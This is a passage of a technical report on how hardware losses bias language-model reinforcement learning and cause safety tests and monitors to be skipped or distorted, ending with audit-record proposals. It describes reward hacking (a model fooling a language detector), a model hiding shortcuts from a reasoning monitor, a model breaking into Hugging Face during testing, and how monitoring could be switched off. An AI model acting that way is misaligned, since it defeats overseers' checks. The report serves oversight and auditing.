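A clean checkpoint from the main run can predict text, but much of the finished model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. In this later stage, the model attempts tasks, software grades the attempts, and each update makes the better-graded behaviour more likely. One complete attempt is called an episode. In a coding episode, the model may spend an hour reading files, running commands and editing a program inside a sandbox.

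Many safety tests also consist of episodes, and a developer may run them on the same machines as reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes one sandbox service that handles both DeepSeek's reinforcement learning and its evaluations. A wrong grade changes the model if it occurs in training, and changes the developer's beliefs about the model if it occurs in a test.

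### Why long episodes suffer most

Suppose the developer of the example run uses its four halls for reinforcement learning, and each hall starts one 10-minute and one 60-minute episode every minute. At any moment, a hall is running the 10 short episodes it started in the last 10 minutes and the 60 long ones it started in the last 60. Six of every seven running episodes are therefore long, although both kinds start equally often.

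If one of the four halls loses power, 70 episodes stop. The table shows how this affects the 480 episodes that the halls started in the previous hour, assuming the model's true success rate is 50% for both kinds.

| What the developer does with the 70 | Short episodes counted | Long episodes counted | Recorded success on long episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resumes them where they stopped | 240 | 240 | 50% |
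| Drops them | 230 | 180 | 50% |
| Counts them as failures | 240 | 240 | 38% |
| Reruns them, if the task determines the length | 240 | 240 | 50% |
| Reruns them, if the model's approach determines the length | 265 | 215 | 50% |

Rerunning interrupted episodes restores the balance between short and long ones only if each task always takes the same time. If the model is equally likely to solve a task in 10 or 60 minutes, the 70 reruns will replace 10 short and 60 long episodes with about 35 of each. *DeepSeek-V4* calls regenerating unfinished answers from scratch "mathematically incorrect" because each interruption makes the model more prone to short answers.

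Failures of single servers interrupt too few episodes to cause much bias. If hour-long episodes each depend on five servers that fail as often as those in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, failures interrupt about one episode in 2,000. The bias becomes serious when a whole data hall goes down or when a service that many episodes share stops working.

### What a false failure teaches

Many systems have the model attempt each task several times and compare the attempts. *GLM-5* (2026) describes training a large open model this way, subtracting the average reward for a task's attempts from each attempt's reward. Training then makes the behaviour in an attempt more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

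For example, a model might make eight attempts at one task, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Without interruption, two short attempts and two long ones would succeed, and the other four would fail. But a hardware loss cuts off the two long attempts just before they finish.

| Treatment of the two lost attempts | Short successes | Long successes | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
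| No loss | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Score them zero | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Score them zero, take the average, then remove them | +0.75 | No effect | −0.25 |
| Remove them, then take the average | +0.67 | No effect | −0.33 |

Scoring interrupted episodes as zero trains the model away from work that was about to succeed. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) removes episodes spoiled by a server crash before averaging, so that the false zeros cannot distort the other scores. Even with those episodes removed, the model learns only from the short successes.

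*GLM-5* describes a method that records why each episode failed and excludes those that ended because the sandbox crashed. If more than half of a group's episodes remain, the method repeats valid ones to restore the group to its planned size. Otherwise, it drops the whole group. The repeats can only come from the remaining episodes, which tend to be short. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar way to exclude episodes and refill groups.

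Handling interrupted episodes correctly depends on knowing why they ended. *Rufus-Air* (2026) records a specific reason for the end of every episode, which separates a finished task from an exhausted budget or a fault in execution. *Maco-RL* (2026) excludes infrastructure failures from training, but in one group of tasks it gives a zero to episodes that exceed their time or step limit, because these may reflect repeated tool calls or invalid output. If the software misidentifies the cause, a model can escape the penalty for using up all the memory or get an undeserved zero for a server failure.

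Penalising an answer cut off by a length limit can be right. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a mathematics model in its last stage of training scored slightly higher in all eight comparisons when overlong answers were penalised than when training ignored them. But a model can learn to stay within a length limit, whereas its only way to avoid being interrupted by a power cut is to finish sooner.

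### Measured effects on training

Nobody appears to have measured how losing a data hall affects reinforcement learning. The closest evidence comes from deliberate faults, sandbox problems, and schedulers that discard slow episodes to save time.

*Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery system for this kind of training. The researchers injected faults with a probability of 0.5 percent. Because each episode has many steps, the faults hit about 9 percent of episodes, and they visibly changed the model's validation curves. If every step carries the same 0.5 percent risk, a 10-step episode has a 5 percent chance of a fault and a 60-step episode has a 26 percent chance.

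Some faults don't end the episode, so dropping interrupted episodes would not catch them. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, an injected out-of-memory error appeared in the sandbox's output. The model treated it as part of the task, changed its next action, and never exposed the real bug.

*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that about 16 percent of a sample of early episodes for a coding model contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. The developers had at first blamed the learning algorithm for slow progress and sudden collapses in training. After they fixed the sandboxes, the error rate fell below 2 percent and collapses happened about a tenth as often. Other things may also have changed in that period, so the fixes may not account for all of the improvement. Most of these faults came from full disks and software bugs, but a service overloaded after a hardware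 loss could cause the same timeouts.

Schedulers that discard slow episodes create nearly the same bias as a power cut. *SortedRL* (2026) tested a scheduler that started many tasks and trained on the first answers to finish. Training shifted towards short answers, and the validation score soon stopped improving. *T1* (2026) describes training a command-line agent with a scheduler that starts about 560 episodes, keeps the first 512 to finish and cancels the rest. In one step it cancelled 48 of 561. The cancelled episodes came disproportionately from the hardest kinds of task, but the counter showed a full batch, which hid the loss.

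The *T1* model still improved from 49 to 64 percent on its main test. Reinforcement learning raised its score by about 20 points on medium tasks but only about 3 on hard ones. Discarding hard episodes may have contributed to the smaller gain, but hard tasks are difficult to learn anyway, and *T1* includes no comparison run that kept those episodes.

Losing a few long episodes may do no harm if others from the same task survive. *TAILROLL* (2026) ends slow episodes early only when their group already has enough finished ones. With a cap of 2 or 5 percent, the reward at the end of a 40-step run was no lower than without early endings. More aggressive cuts lowered the reward. Each setting had only one run, so this is weak evidence that 5 percent is safe. A power cut also ends episodes whether or not their group has enough finished ones.

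Studies of length limits suggest that a model can adapt to interruptions. In *PAEC* (2026), the limit at first cut off about a tenth of the answers, and this share fell as the model learned to write shorter ones. In *Part I* (2025), leaving cut-off answers out of training also led to shorter answers when the limit was short. Hardware loss that repeatedly interrupts long episodes could therefore train a model to produce shorter ones, whether the developer drops the interrupted episodes or scores them zero.

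### Resuming an episode

Resuming avoids the length bias, but it requires saving more than the model's text. Zhou and colleagues save the text, the files in the sandbox and the programs running there, all from the same moment. If the text says that the model has installed a library but the restored files lack it, the model continues from a state that never existed. *Belayer* pauses the sandbox and takes its snapshot while the model is writing its next response, because the sandbox is idle then. It treats a snapshot as usable only when every part is complete, similar to the way a commit record marks a checkpoint as complete.

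Repeating the interrupted command is risky because it may already have taken effect. A command that adds a line to a file, for example, would add it twice. Zhou and colleagues return to the last snapshot and let the model choose its next actions again. DeepSeek's sandbox service logs every command with its result. If the sandbox survives an interruption, the service replays the logged results when training resumes, without running the commands again.

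DeepSeek also logs each piece of text as the model produces it, so another GPU can read the partial answer and continue. Regenerating the answer with the same random numbers would also avoid the bias if the software were fully deterministic, but it would repeat all the computing. *RLBoost* (2025) tested moving partial answers to healthy machines by removing three of six generating machines partway through a step. Compared with restarting those answers, moving them reduced the added delay by 33 percent when the loss came after 100 seconds and by 76 percent when it came after 200 seconds.

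Replacing a failed machine takes much less time than running a long episode. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) reports a replacement time of 119 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter model, while the slowest outputs took 1,050 seconds. If a whole hall is lost, though, the developer can resume the episodes running there only if their logs and snapshots are stored elsewhere. Otherwise, the developer should mark the episodes as missing and schedule the same tasks again, though this still leaves some bias towards short attempts.

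### When the grade goes missing

An episode can finish without getting a grade. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) describes a system that grades each program in a second sandbox. If that sandbox fails, the trainer tries again, and if it still gets no grade, it collects a new episode. A program gets a zero only if it fails its tests or the software can't apply its change.

A simpler system might return a default score when the grading service doesn't answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives a formula for the damage. If a is the share of wrong answers that the grader marks right, and b is the share of right answers that it marks wrong, the useful training signal shrinks to

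1 − a − b

times its normal strength. If the service is down for 10 percent of episodes and the default is zero, then a = 0 and b = 0.1, so the signal falls to 90 percent. A default of 1 gives the same result. At *KAT-Coder*, a bug reversed 6 to 7 percent of the grades. If it affected right and wrong answers equally, the signal fell to about 87 percent.

The formula assumes that grading errors are random. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites a study in which training tolerated random errors at rates of up to 15 percent with little loss, because they average out. Errors that always affect the same kind of work don't average out. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a grader that failed every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another inserted repeated words that fooled the language detector. If the grader fails everything in one subject,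 the model can learn nothing useful about it.

An outage could cause either kind of error. If all tasks share one grading service, a short outage affects a fairly random sample. But if the lost hall held the only grader for cybersecurity tasks, every cybersecurity episode gets the default until the service returns. The most dangerous default would be a pass from a grader that looks for deception, because training would reward any deception that occurred during the outage.

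Faulty grades can also resemble ordinary failures. Yan and colleagues found that one defective grading sandbox had wrongly given four scores of zero. They never learned the cause, because the system had already deleted the sandbox. In another case, tests stopped after 300 seconds because a setting was missing, so correct programs with slow tests failed until the team raised the limit to 1,800 seconds. Such a time limit adds a second bias against long work, even if the episode itself ran without trouble.

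### Episodes from a discarded model

Large systems often generate episodes on one set of GPUs and update the model on another. Finished episodes wait in a queue, so some come from a slightly older version of the model. *GLM-5* logs the versions that produced each episode and discards it if

current version − oldest version used > limit

This test can fail after a rollback. Suppose the limit is 5, and the trainer loses its state at version 940 and returns to version 900. The queue still holds an episode from version 940. The trainer's version minus the episode's is 900 − 940 = −40, which is below the limit, so the software accepts an episode from a model that the rollback discarded. The generating GPUs may still hold that model and keep producing episodes from it. When the trainer reaches version 940 again, the version labels on these episodes will match the trainer's, even though the parameters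 may differ.

The developer can prevent this by emptying the queue at every rollback and reloading the generating GPUs from the restored checkpoint. *Maco-RL* instead saves the queues in the checkpoint along with the model and its version number, which keeps them consistent and preserves finished work. A hash of the parameters would be a safer label than a version number.

The harm is probably small if the rollback is short. *GLM-5* also logs the probability the old model gave each token, compares it with the current model's, and ignores tokens where the two differ too much. This works even if the version label is wrong. *RLAX* (2025), which limits how old an episode's model may be, resumed from its latest checkpoint after several unplanned interruptions with no visible change in its learning curves. But a small effect on rare behaviour might not show in those curves.

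### Thirty missing results in a safety test

Suppose a developer tests whether a model can break into computer systems. The test has 200 tasks, and the developer has promised extra safeguards if the model passes at least 50 percent. A data hall loses power during the test, when the model has passed 90 tasks and failed 80. The other 30 have no result.

| Treatment of the 30 lost tasks | Calculation | Score |
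|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 90 / 200 | 45% |
| Leave them out | 90 / 170 | 53% |
| Count them as passes | 120 / 200 | 60% |

Counting lost episodes as failures puts the model under the threshold, although nobody saw it fail those tasks. In a test for a dangerous ability, this is the unsafe choice, because each loss makes the model look less dangerous. Long tasks are the most likely to be lost, and they may be the ones that most resemble a real attack. In a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests, counting losses as failures is the cautious choice, because it makes the model look less safe.

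Leaving the missing tasks out gives an accurate score only if the model would have passed them as often as the rest. If it does worse on long tasks and would have passed only 9 of the 30, its true score is 49.5 percent, not 53 percent. The developer should report a range of 45 to 60 percent and act on the upper end until staff have rerun the missing tasks. Staff can stop the reruns once the model has passed 10 tasks, which brings it to the threshold, or failed 21, which means it can no longer reach it.

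The 30 missing tasks leave 15 percentage points of the score undetermined, a wider range than chance alone would produce. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 episodes on a coding test called SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

Incomplete tests do occur. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. Depending on the results of the 23 missing tasks, a score on the full test could fall anywhere in a 4.6-point range. *DeepSeek-V4* leaves some entries blank for rival models whose online services were too busy to answer, which is better than recording a zero. These were ordinary capability tests, but OpenAI also uses capability measurements to inform decisions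 under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

A hardware loss may also destroy only part of the evidence. The AI developer Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which records everything the model did and wrote, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A model may write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no booking. If the sandbox disappears before grading, the transcript may survive without the outcome. Staff should then mark the result as missing rather than rely on what the model wrote. The transcript may also have gaps. *ClawGym II* (2026) warns that a finished request does not guarantee that the software has written all its records.

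### Tests that finish under the wrong conditions

After losing a hall, staff may move a test to fewer or different machines. Every task may still finish, but the new conditions may change the score. Yan and colleagues ran the official, correct solutions to the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks under various conditions, and the verdicts on 15 of them changed. Blocking network access changed 11, and limiting processor use changed the other four. In a larger collection, 22 correct solutions ran out of memory with 8 gigabytes but passed with 16. Yan and colleagues also cite studies by Segato and Adamczewski in which resource settings and rebuilt software changed the results of coding tests.

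If a correct solution can fail a task for lack of memory, so can a model with a dangerous ability. Yan and colleagues guard against this by checking, before training begins, that each task's known solution passes and an empty one fails. This takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task, or 12 to 28 sandbox-hours for a 200-task test, and staff can run the checks in many sandboxes at once.

That check covers the sandbox but not the software that serves the model. In one *T1* experiment, a wrong setting caused 98.3 percent of attempts to summarise a long episode to fail. The model continued with only a fragment of its history, repeated finished work and took an average of 30 turns instead of 22, but episodes and rewards kept arriving as usual. A similar fault in a safety test would lower scores most on long tasks, and staff might not notice because no results would be missing. After moving a test,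 staff can repeat some long tasks that the same model completed before the loss. Scores vary by several points from run to run, so they would need many repeats to detect anything but a large drop.

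## Whether a hardware loss can cause a safety check to be skipped

A hardware loss might also keep a safety check from running at all, leaving staff without even the questionable score they would get from a check that finished under the wrong conditions. Whether this happens depends on what triggers the check and whether work stops when no result arrives.

### What triggers a check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared AI companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they typically call for tests during training and both before and after deployment. OpenAI treats use by its own staff as a separate stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes containing models in sandboxes during research, testing their alignment (whether they behave as intended) for internal deployment, and adding protection against misuse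 for release.

Some checks depend on how much computing has gone into a model. OpenAI's first framework called for tests of dangerous abilities at least once for every doubling of effective training compute, according to a summary titled *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Such a rule can miss progress that needs little computing. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* notes that the company can now sometimes improve a model without a major new training run, and calls for more frequent testing.

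Other checks are done on a schedule. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers Anthropic's public models, as well as internal models when the company decides that they could add significant risk.

A model's capabilities can also trigger a safety check. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise this framework. In September it proposed a check triggered by the decision to continue a training run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier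 reinforcement learning run.

| Trigger | Example | Effect of losing a hall |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A test at every doubling | The test comes due later because training slows, and a rollback may upset the count |
| Calendar | Anthropic's Risk Reports | The deadline stays the same, with less hardware to meet it |
| Ability | OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds | The developer may not learn that the model has crossed a threshold until the tests finish |
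| A decision | Release | The decision can wait for the test |

Deadlines set by calendar date are the easiest to miss after a hardware loss. A set of tests that takes two weeks on all the example run's hardware takes nearly 19 days on three quarters of it.

Whether the law covers a model also depends on training compute. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models covered by California's frontier AI act or by the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk. As adopted, the EU act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's threshold is 10²⁶. If each GPU in the example run does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the run passes the EU threshold after about nine days and ends its two months at 6.8 × 10²⁵. Restarts make the count ambiguous because the run repeats about 11 percent of its steps. But counting the repeated steps changes the date the run passes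 the EU threshold by only about a day, so rollbacks are unlikely to keep a model outside the law for long.

### Who can proceed without a result

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, can ask for further evaluation, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. If a power cut stopped a test the group had requested, leadership could wait for the test to be completed or go ahead without it. The group also reports to a committee of the board, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025).

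The same overview quotes Google's rule that internal councils review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an "alert threshold". Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the threshold for help with cyberattacks, according to a comparison of safety tests by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. A rule like this applies only when a test produces a score, so the councils have no alert to respond to if the test never finishes.

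Anthropic decides for itself which internal models belong in a Risk Report. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of the reports, according to the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, separate documents cover legal duties that go beyond the policy, so the policy alone does not list every check that losing a data hall might delay.

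OpenAI's September proposal would make it easier to stop a run. Several senior managers would review the safety documentation, and each could veto the run, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026). The veto would help with a missing test only if the documentation showed that the test was missing.

### Training takes the remaining machines

Losing a data hall could delay a safety test if tests and training share machines and training has priority on the hardware that is left. Kokolis and colleagues studied Meta research clusters where both conditions held, and large training jobs could displace the many small jobs that evaluated models. They did not identify any of the displaced jobs as safety tests.

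The computing a test needs is a poor reason to postpone it. Suppose the example run's developer wants to run 200 tasks five times each, and the longest attempt takes an hour. The 2-terabyte working copy of the model fits on 32 GPUs with enough memory left for computation, so one replica's 2,048 GPUs can run 64 copies. Each copy handles about 16 attempts at once, so the whole test takes about an hour. With 12 replicas left after the loss of a hall, using one of them for an hour takes away the equivalent of five minutes of training, plus the time to load the model and rejoin the run. The developer would also need enough ordinary servers for 1,000 sandboxes.

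A scheduler can still make a small test look very disruptive. If it takes just 32 GPUs from a replica, the other 2,016 stop too. Reserving some machines in a different hall for tests avoids this problem.

After one of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused many research jobs until it could move them to more secure environments. Capacity was short, and the company is moving safety and alignment work first, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Because the migration was planned, staff had time to choose the order. After a power cut, the scheduler makes the first choices automatically, using priorities staff set beforehand.

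Constant monitoring is harder to protect than a single test because it uses far more computing. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as its Sol model. It estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored. Suppose the four halls normally spend 100 units of computing on generating episodes and 20 on monitoring them. Losing one hall leaves 90 units, enough for 75 units of episodes and 15 of monitoring. Turning the monitoring off would raise episode generation to 90 units, recovering more than half of the lost output. A developer in a hurry would gain much more from this than from postponing an hour-long test.

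### A rollback leaves the schedule wrong

Software may start a test automatically when training reaches a certain point. If the example run is tested at every doubling of compute, the last three tests fall at steps 64,800, 129,600 and 259,200, when the run ends.

Suppose the software starts the test at step 129,600 and writes "started" in a database outside the cluster. A hall then loses power, which stops the test and sends the run back to step 129,500. When training reaches step 129,600 again, the software finds the old entry and does not restart the test. The next test is due 30 days later, when the run ends.

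Keeping the entry in the training state would make this mistake less likely, because the rollback would erase the entry and the software would start the test again. At worst, this would usually produce a duplicate. A more reliable rule is to start a test whenever the run is at or past the scheduled step and no complete result exists, and to mark the test as done only after saving the results.

No developer has reported losing a safety check this way, but the individual parts of the mistake are realistic. Most of the resume faults that Wen and colleagues found at Amazon involved progress counters, and none raised an error. Staff could catch a missed test by comparing the list of tests due with the results before the next stage begins.

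### The test covers a model that no longer exists

An ordinary restart does not make a tested checkpoint obsolete, because staff can test only saved checkpoints and the run normally resumes from the newest one. The run would go back to a point before the tested checkpoint only if that checkpoint was lost with the hall or if staff discarded it, perhaps because they had found a silent fault. The test result would then describe a model that the run had abandoned.

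Testing the final model again prevents this, but developers differ in how close to the final model they test. All results in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) come from a "near-final" checkpoint, while the company's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses the deployed checkpoint unless it states otherwise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) mentions final checkpoints for one finding, that the model has no plausible chance of reaching the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

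| Model | Version tested | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | Near-final checkpoint | xAI |
| Grok 4.20 | Deployed checkpoint unless stated; early version for outside testers | xAI |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Final checkpoints for the self-improvement finding | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | Released version in the final rounds | Future of Life Institute |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 | No statement in the comparison | Future of Life Institute |

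For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots from different points in training as well as the final release candidate. This is safer because even if a rollback made an earlier result obsolete, the test of the release candidate would remain.

Outside testing is more vulnerable to a hardware loss. Grok 4.20's outside testers had only an early version when they tested its refusals and looked for deception and scheming. If a rollback had changed the model after that, their results would have applied to a version that xAI never released. But ordinary training after the handover also makes the released model differ from the tested one, so a hardware loss would only have added to that difference.

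### The results disappear

A hall could also fail after a test has finished but before anyone has copied the results elsewhere. This is easy to prevent. If each of the 1,000 attempts leaves a megabyte of text, the whole record is one gigabyte, which a server can send to another region in seconds. Snapshots of the sandboxes take more space, but staff need them only until the grades are final.

If the results disappear, staff can repeat the test if they still have the checkpoint, but an automatic deletion schedule may have removed it. Under the schedule suggested earlier for the example run, the software would delete the checkpoint from step 129,600 once it was 1,000 steps old, because 129,600 is not a multiple of 1,000. That gives staff less than six hours to notice the loss. The software should therefore keep every tested checkpoint until the results are safely stored in two places.

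Losing a safety check's results causes the check to be skipped only if someone accepts a remembered score, or a neighbouring checkpoint's results as close enough, instead of rerunning the check. A score without its transcripts gives an auditor little to examine.

### Monitors that stop or lose their signal

In OpenAI's monitoring system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

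The detectors probably run alongside the model and stop when it stops. The investigators may run on other machines, perhaps in another hall. If only those machines failed, the model could keep working while suspicious cases piled up unexamined.

OpenAI's September proposal would pause a job automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, 杨 reports. That helps when staff are busy with a power cut, but a monitor whose machines are down can't send an alert. The training software therefore also needs a regular signal that the monitor is working, and it should pause when the signal stops. However, a fault in the monitor can then halt training, which gives staff a reason to disable the rule during an outage.

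A monitor can also keep running after what it measures has changed. OpenAI's automated investigators examine the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. If a restart loaded an old configuration, a penalty meant for taking shortcuts could also apply to reasoning that mentions them, which could change the reasoning the investigators read.

The model might then learn to stop mentioning shortcuts without taking fewer of them, and a monitor that counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would show an improvement. Every scheduled check would still run, so a list of completed checks would not reveal the problem.

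OpenAI used 13 evaluations to measure how well another model could infer GPT-5.4 Thinking's behaviour from its reasoning. Running a few of them before and after a restart that changed the code or settings would show whether the reasoning was still informative. The results need careful reading, because GPT-5.4 scored worse on two groups of tests, and staff who read the transcripts concluded that much of the drop probably came from the grading.

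### Late and missing checks that developers have admitted

In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit in its policy. It said the extra time allowed better testing, and it extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

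OpenAI's lapse was more serious. It had underestimated the abilities of the model that broke into Hugging Face and so was not monitoring it, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. The break-in happened during testing, before any decision to release the model.

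Developers also leave out tests on purpose, sometimes for sensible reasons, so a set of tests can shrink without any machine failing. OpenAI plans to drop the two groups of tests with doubtful grading from future system cards until it has repaired them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google left out two tests of AI research ability for Gemini 2.5 Pro because of security concerns about internet access.

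None of these cases links a skipped safety check to a hardware loss. Such a link could still exist, since the public would know of it only if a developer disclosed both the missed check and its cause. The nearest example is OpenAI's incomplete coding test for o3 and o4-mini, though that test measured capability. The Future of Life Institute lists the same number of tasks, 477, for GPT-5, so the incomplete version, which began with a technical problem, may have become the standard test.

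### Whether a delay turns into an omission

People who think the risk is small can point out that humans decide whether to release a model, and that a missing test result does not count as a pass. Losing a data hall also delays the model, so staff may have as much time for tests as before. If one test is unavailable, others may check for some of the same problems. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), for example, combines fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits.

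Some evidence suggests that developers will accept delays for safety. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence. Earlier, it stopped using a new model internally after several incidents and built new tests from the failures. But both decisions followed alarming behaviour, and a missed test would come with no such warning. The decisions are therefore weaker evidence of what a developer would do if the only problem were a data hall failure that prevented a test.

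The opposing argument is that a delay often shortens a check but rarely removes it. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 500 attempts on average. The behavior has an 86 percent chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 attempts. If staff cut the test to 250 attempts to meet a release date, the chance falls to 39 percent. If the behavior doesn't appear, the developer could truthfully state in its published report that it ran the test and found nothing.

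Checks during training are even weaker, because training usually continues unless someone stops it. In the example run, software handles most of the nine or so restarts a day, and no restart requires a safety result. A test before release can also come too late. In the Hugging Face break-in, the model did the damage while OpenAI was still testing it.

Requiring safety documentation before a run continues could close this gap, but staff can't write a new safety case nine times a day. A workable rule would let the run resume automatically if the code, settings and monitoring are unchanged and no safety test is overdue. Any other restart would need a person's approval.

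Before release, a hardware loss is more likely to delay a safety check than to cause it to be skipped, provided that the final model has to pass a full set of tests and nobody can shorten the set without recording it. During training, a check can be skipped unless the software stops when a result or a monitor is missing. Public documents rarely cover whether the software does this, although OpenAI does set out what staff should do when an alert arrives.

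## Records and tests an auditor should ask for

An auditor usually arrives after training has ended, when the failed machines may already have been scrapped. The auditor then has to rely on the developer's records, the checkpoints it kept, and any steps it is willing to repeat.

### The lineage record, field by field

A lineage record is a log that links every checkpoint to the one before it. The software should add an entry whenever the run saves a checkpoint, loses machines, restarts or changes its code, and whenever staff test the model. Each entry needs these fields:

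| Field | Contents | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Number, time and event | For example, entry 1,063, 14:49, restart | Gives the order of events |
| Step | The last completed step | Allows a count of discarded steps |
| Parent | Hash of the checkpoint this state came from | Separates two models with the same step number |
| State hashes | One each for the parameters, optimizer state and counters | Narrows down which part came back wrong |
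| Text | Documents used and documents discarded | Exposes skipped or repeated text |
| Code and settings | Hashes of the code, libraries and configuration | Exposes an old version on a replacement server |
| Machines | Serial numbers of GPUs that joined or left | Dates the arrival of a GPU that later proves faulty |
| Cause and decision | What failed, and who or what chose the restart point | Separates automatic restarts from human choices |
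| Previous entry | Hash of the entry before | Exposes later edits |

The parent field needs room for several hashes, because a model's weights can come from more than one checkpoint. Poolside, for example, made the final base version of its Laguna XS.2 model by averaging the last ten checkpoints.

Poolside already keeps much of this information. Its system gives every run a unique ID and can trace any checkpoint, test result or deployed copy back to the run that produced it, and a piece of training text back to its source document. Poolside built the system to speed up research, so a developer can have reasons to keep such a record apart from audits.

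The record is small. In two months, the example run saves about 2,600 checkpoints and restarts about 565 times, which makes roughly 3,200 entries. At 10 kilobytes each, these take up about 32 megabytes, not counting the entries for tests and code changes.

### A lost hall in the record

Suppose the example run is saving the checkpoint for step 86,500 when hall 3 loses power. The run restarts on the other three halls. These are the main fields, with hashes shortened to four characters:

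| Entry | Time | Event | Step | Replicas | State hash | Previous entry | This entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,061 | 14:02 | Checkpoint complete | 86,400 | 16 | 7c41 | e90b | 3fa8 |
| 1,062 | 14:34 | Hall 3 lost, 1,024 servers removed, save of step 86,500 unfinished | 86,503 | 12 | None | 3fa8 | b2d6 |
| 1,063 | 14:49 | Restart from entry 1,061, 103 steps discarded | 86,400 | 12 | 7c41 | b2d6 | 5c19 |
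| 1,064 | 15:24 | Checkpoint complete | 86,500 | 12 | a05e | 5c19 | d774 |

The state hash here covers the parameters and optimizer state, which every replica holds in full. The hash is 7c41 at both the save and the restart, so the run restored what it had saved. The data system also has to count the text from the 103 discarded steps as unread.

The run reached step 86,500 twice, first with 16 replicas and then with 12. Only the second attempt produced a complete checkpoint, but files from the first may still be on disk. A test result should therefore include the identifier a05e as well as the step number.

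### How a chain of hashes exposes an edit

The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's own contents and the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(contents of entry n, hₙ₋₁)

If somebody later changes "103 steps discarded" to "3 steps discarded", the hash of entry 1,063 will no longer be 5c19. Entry 1,064 will still contain 5c19, so the mismatch exposes the edit.

A careful forger would also recalculate the hash of every later entry. To guard against this, the developer can deposit the latest hash with an outsider once a day. A forger could then change only the entries made since the last deposit without being detected. The hashes disclose nothing about the model, and two months of daily deposits take less than 2 kilobytes if the developer uses SHA-256, a common type of hash that is 32 bytes long.

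The chain can't show that the numbers were right when the software first recorded them, because the software hashes a corrupted state like any other. The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody entered. To find missing events, an auditor has to compare the record with logs from other systems, such as the job scheduler, the power equipment and the inventory of replaced parts. If a server was removed from the inventory on a day when the lineage record has no machine change, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

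### Tying each test result to a model

Every test result should include the hash of the tested weights. The software that loads the model should calculate this hash from the files it reads, because a person copying it from a file name could copy the wrong one. The result should also include how many attempts staff planned, finished and lost.

The developer should release a model only if every required result includes that model's hash, or a named person has explained in writing why an earlier result still applies.

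| Relation of the tested model to the released one | What release should require |
|---|---|
| Same weights and settings | Nothing more |
| Same weights, different settings | New runs of the tests that the settings could affect |
| Released model is a compressed or converted copy | New tests on the copy |
| Tested model is an earlier checkpoint of the same run | New tests or a written reason |
| Tested model belongs to steps the run discarded | New tests |

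A written reason for relying on tests of an earlier checkpoint is useful if it lists the training done since then and compares that checkpoint with the current version on at least some of the tasks. Without this evidence, an auditor cannot check a statement that "no significant changes" occurred.

Settings need their own hash because they can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Poolside doubled the length of text its final checkpoint could handle, from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, by changing one scale factor, without any training. A safety test at the shorter length would have the correct weights hash but would not cover longer texts.

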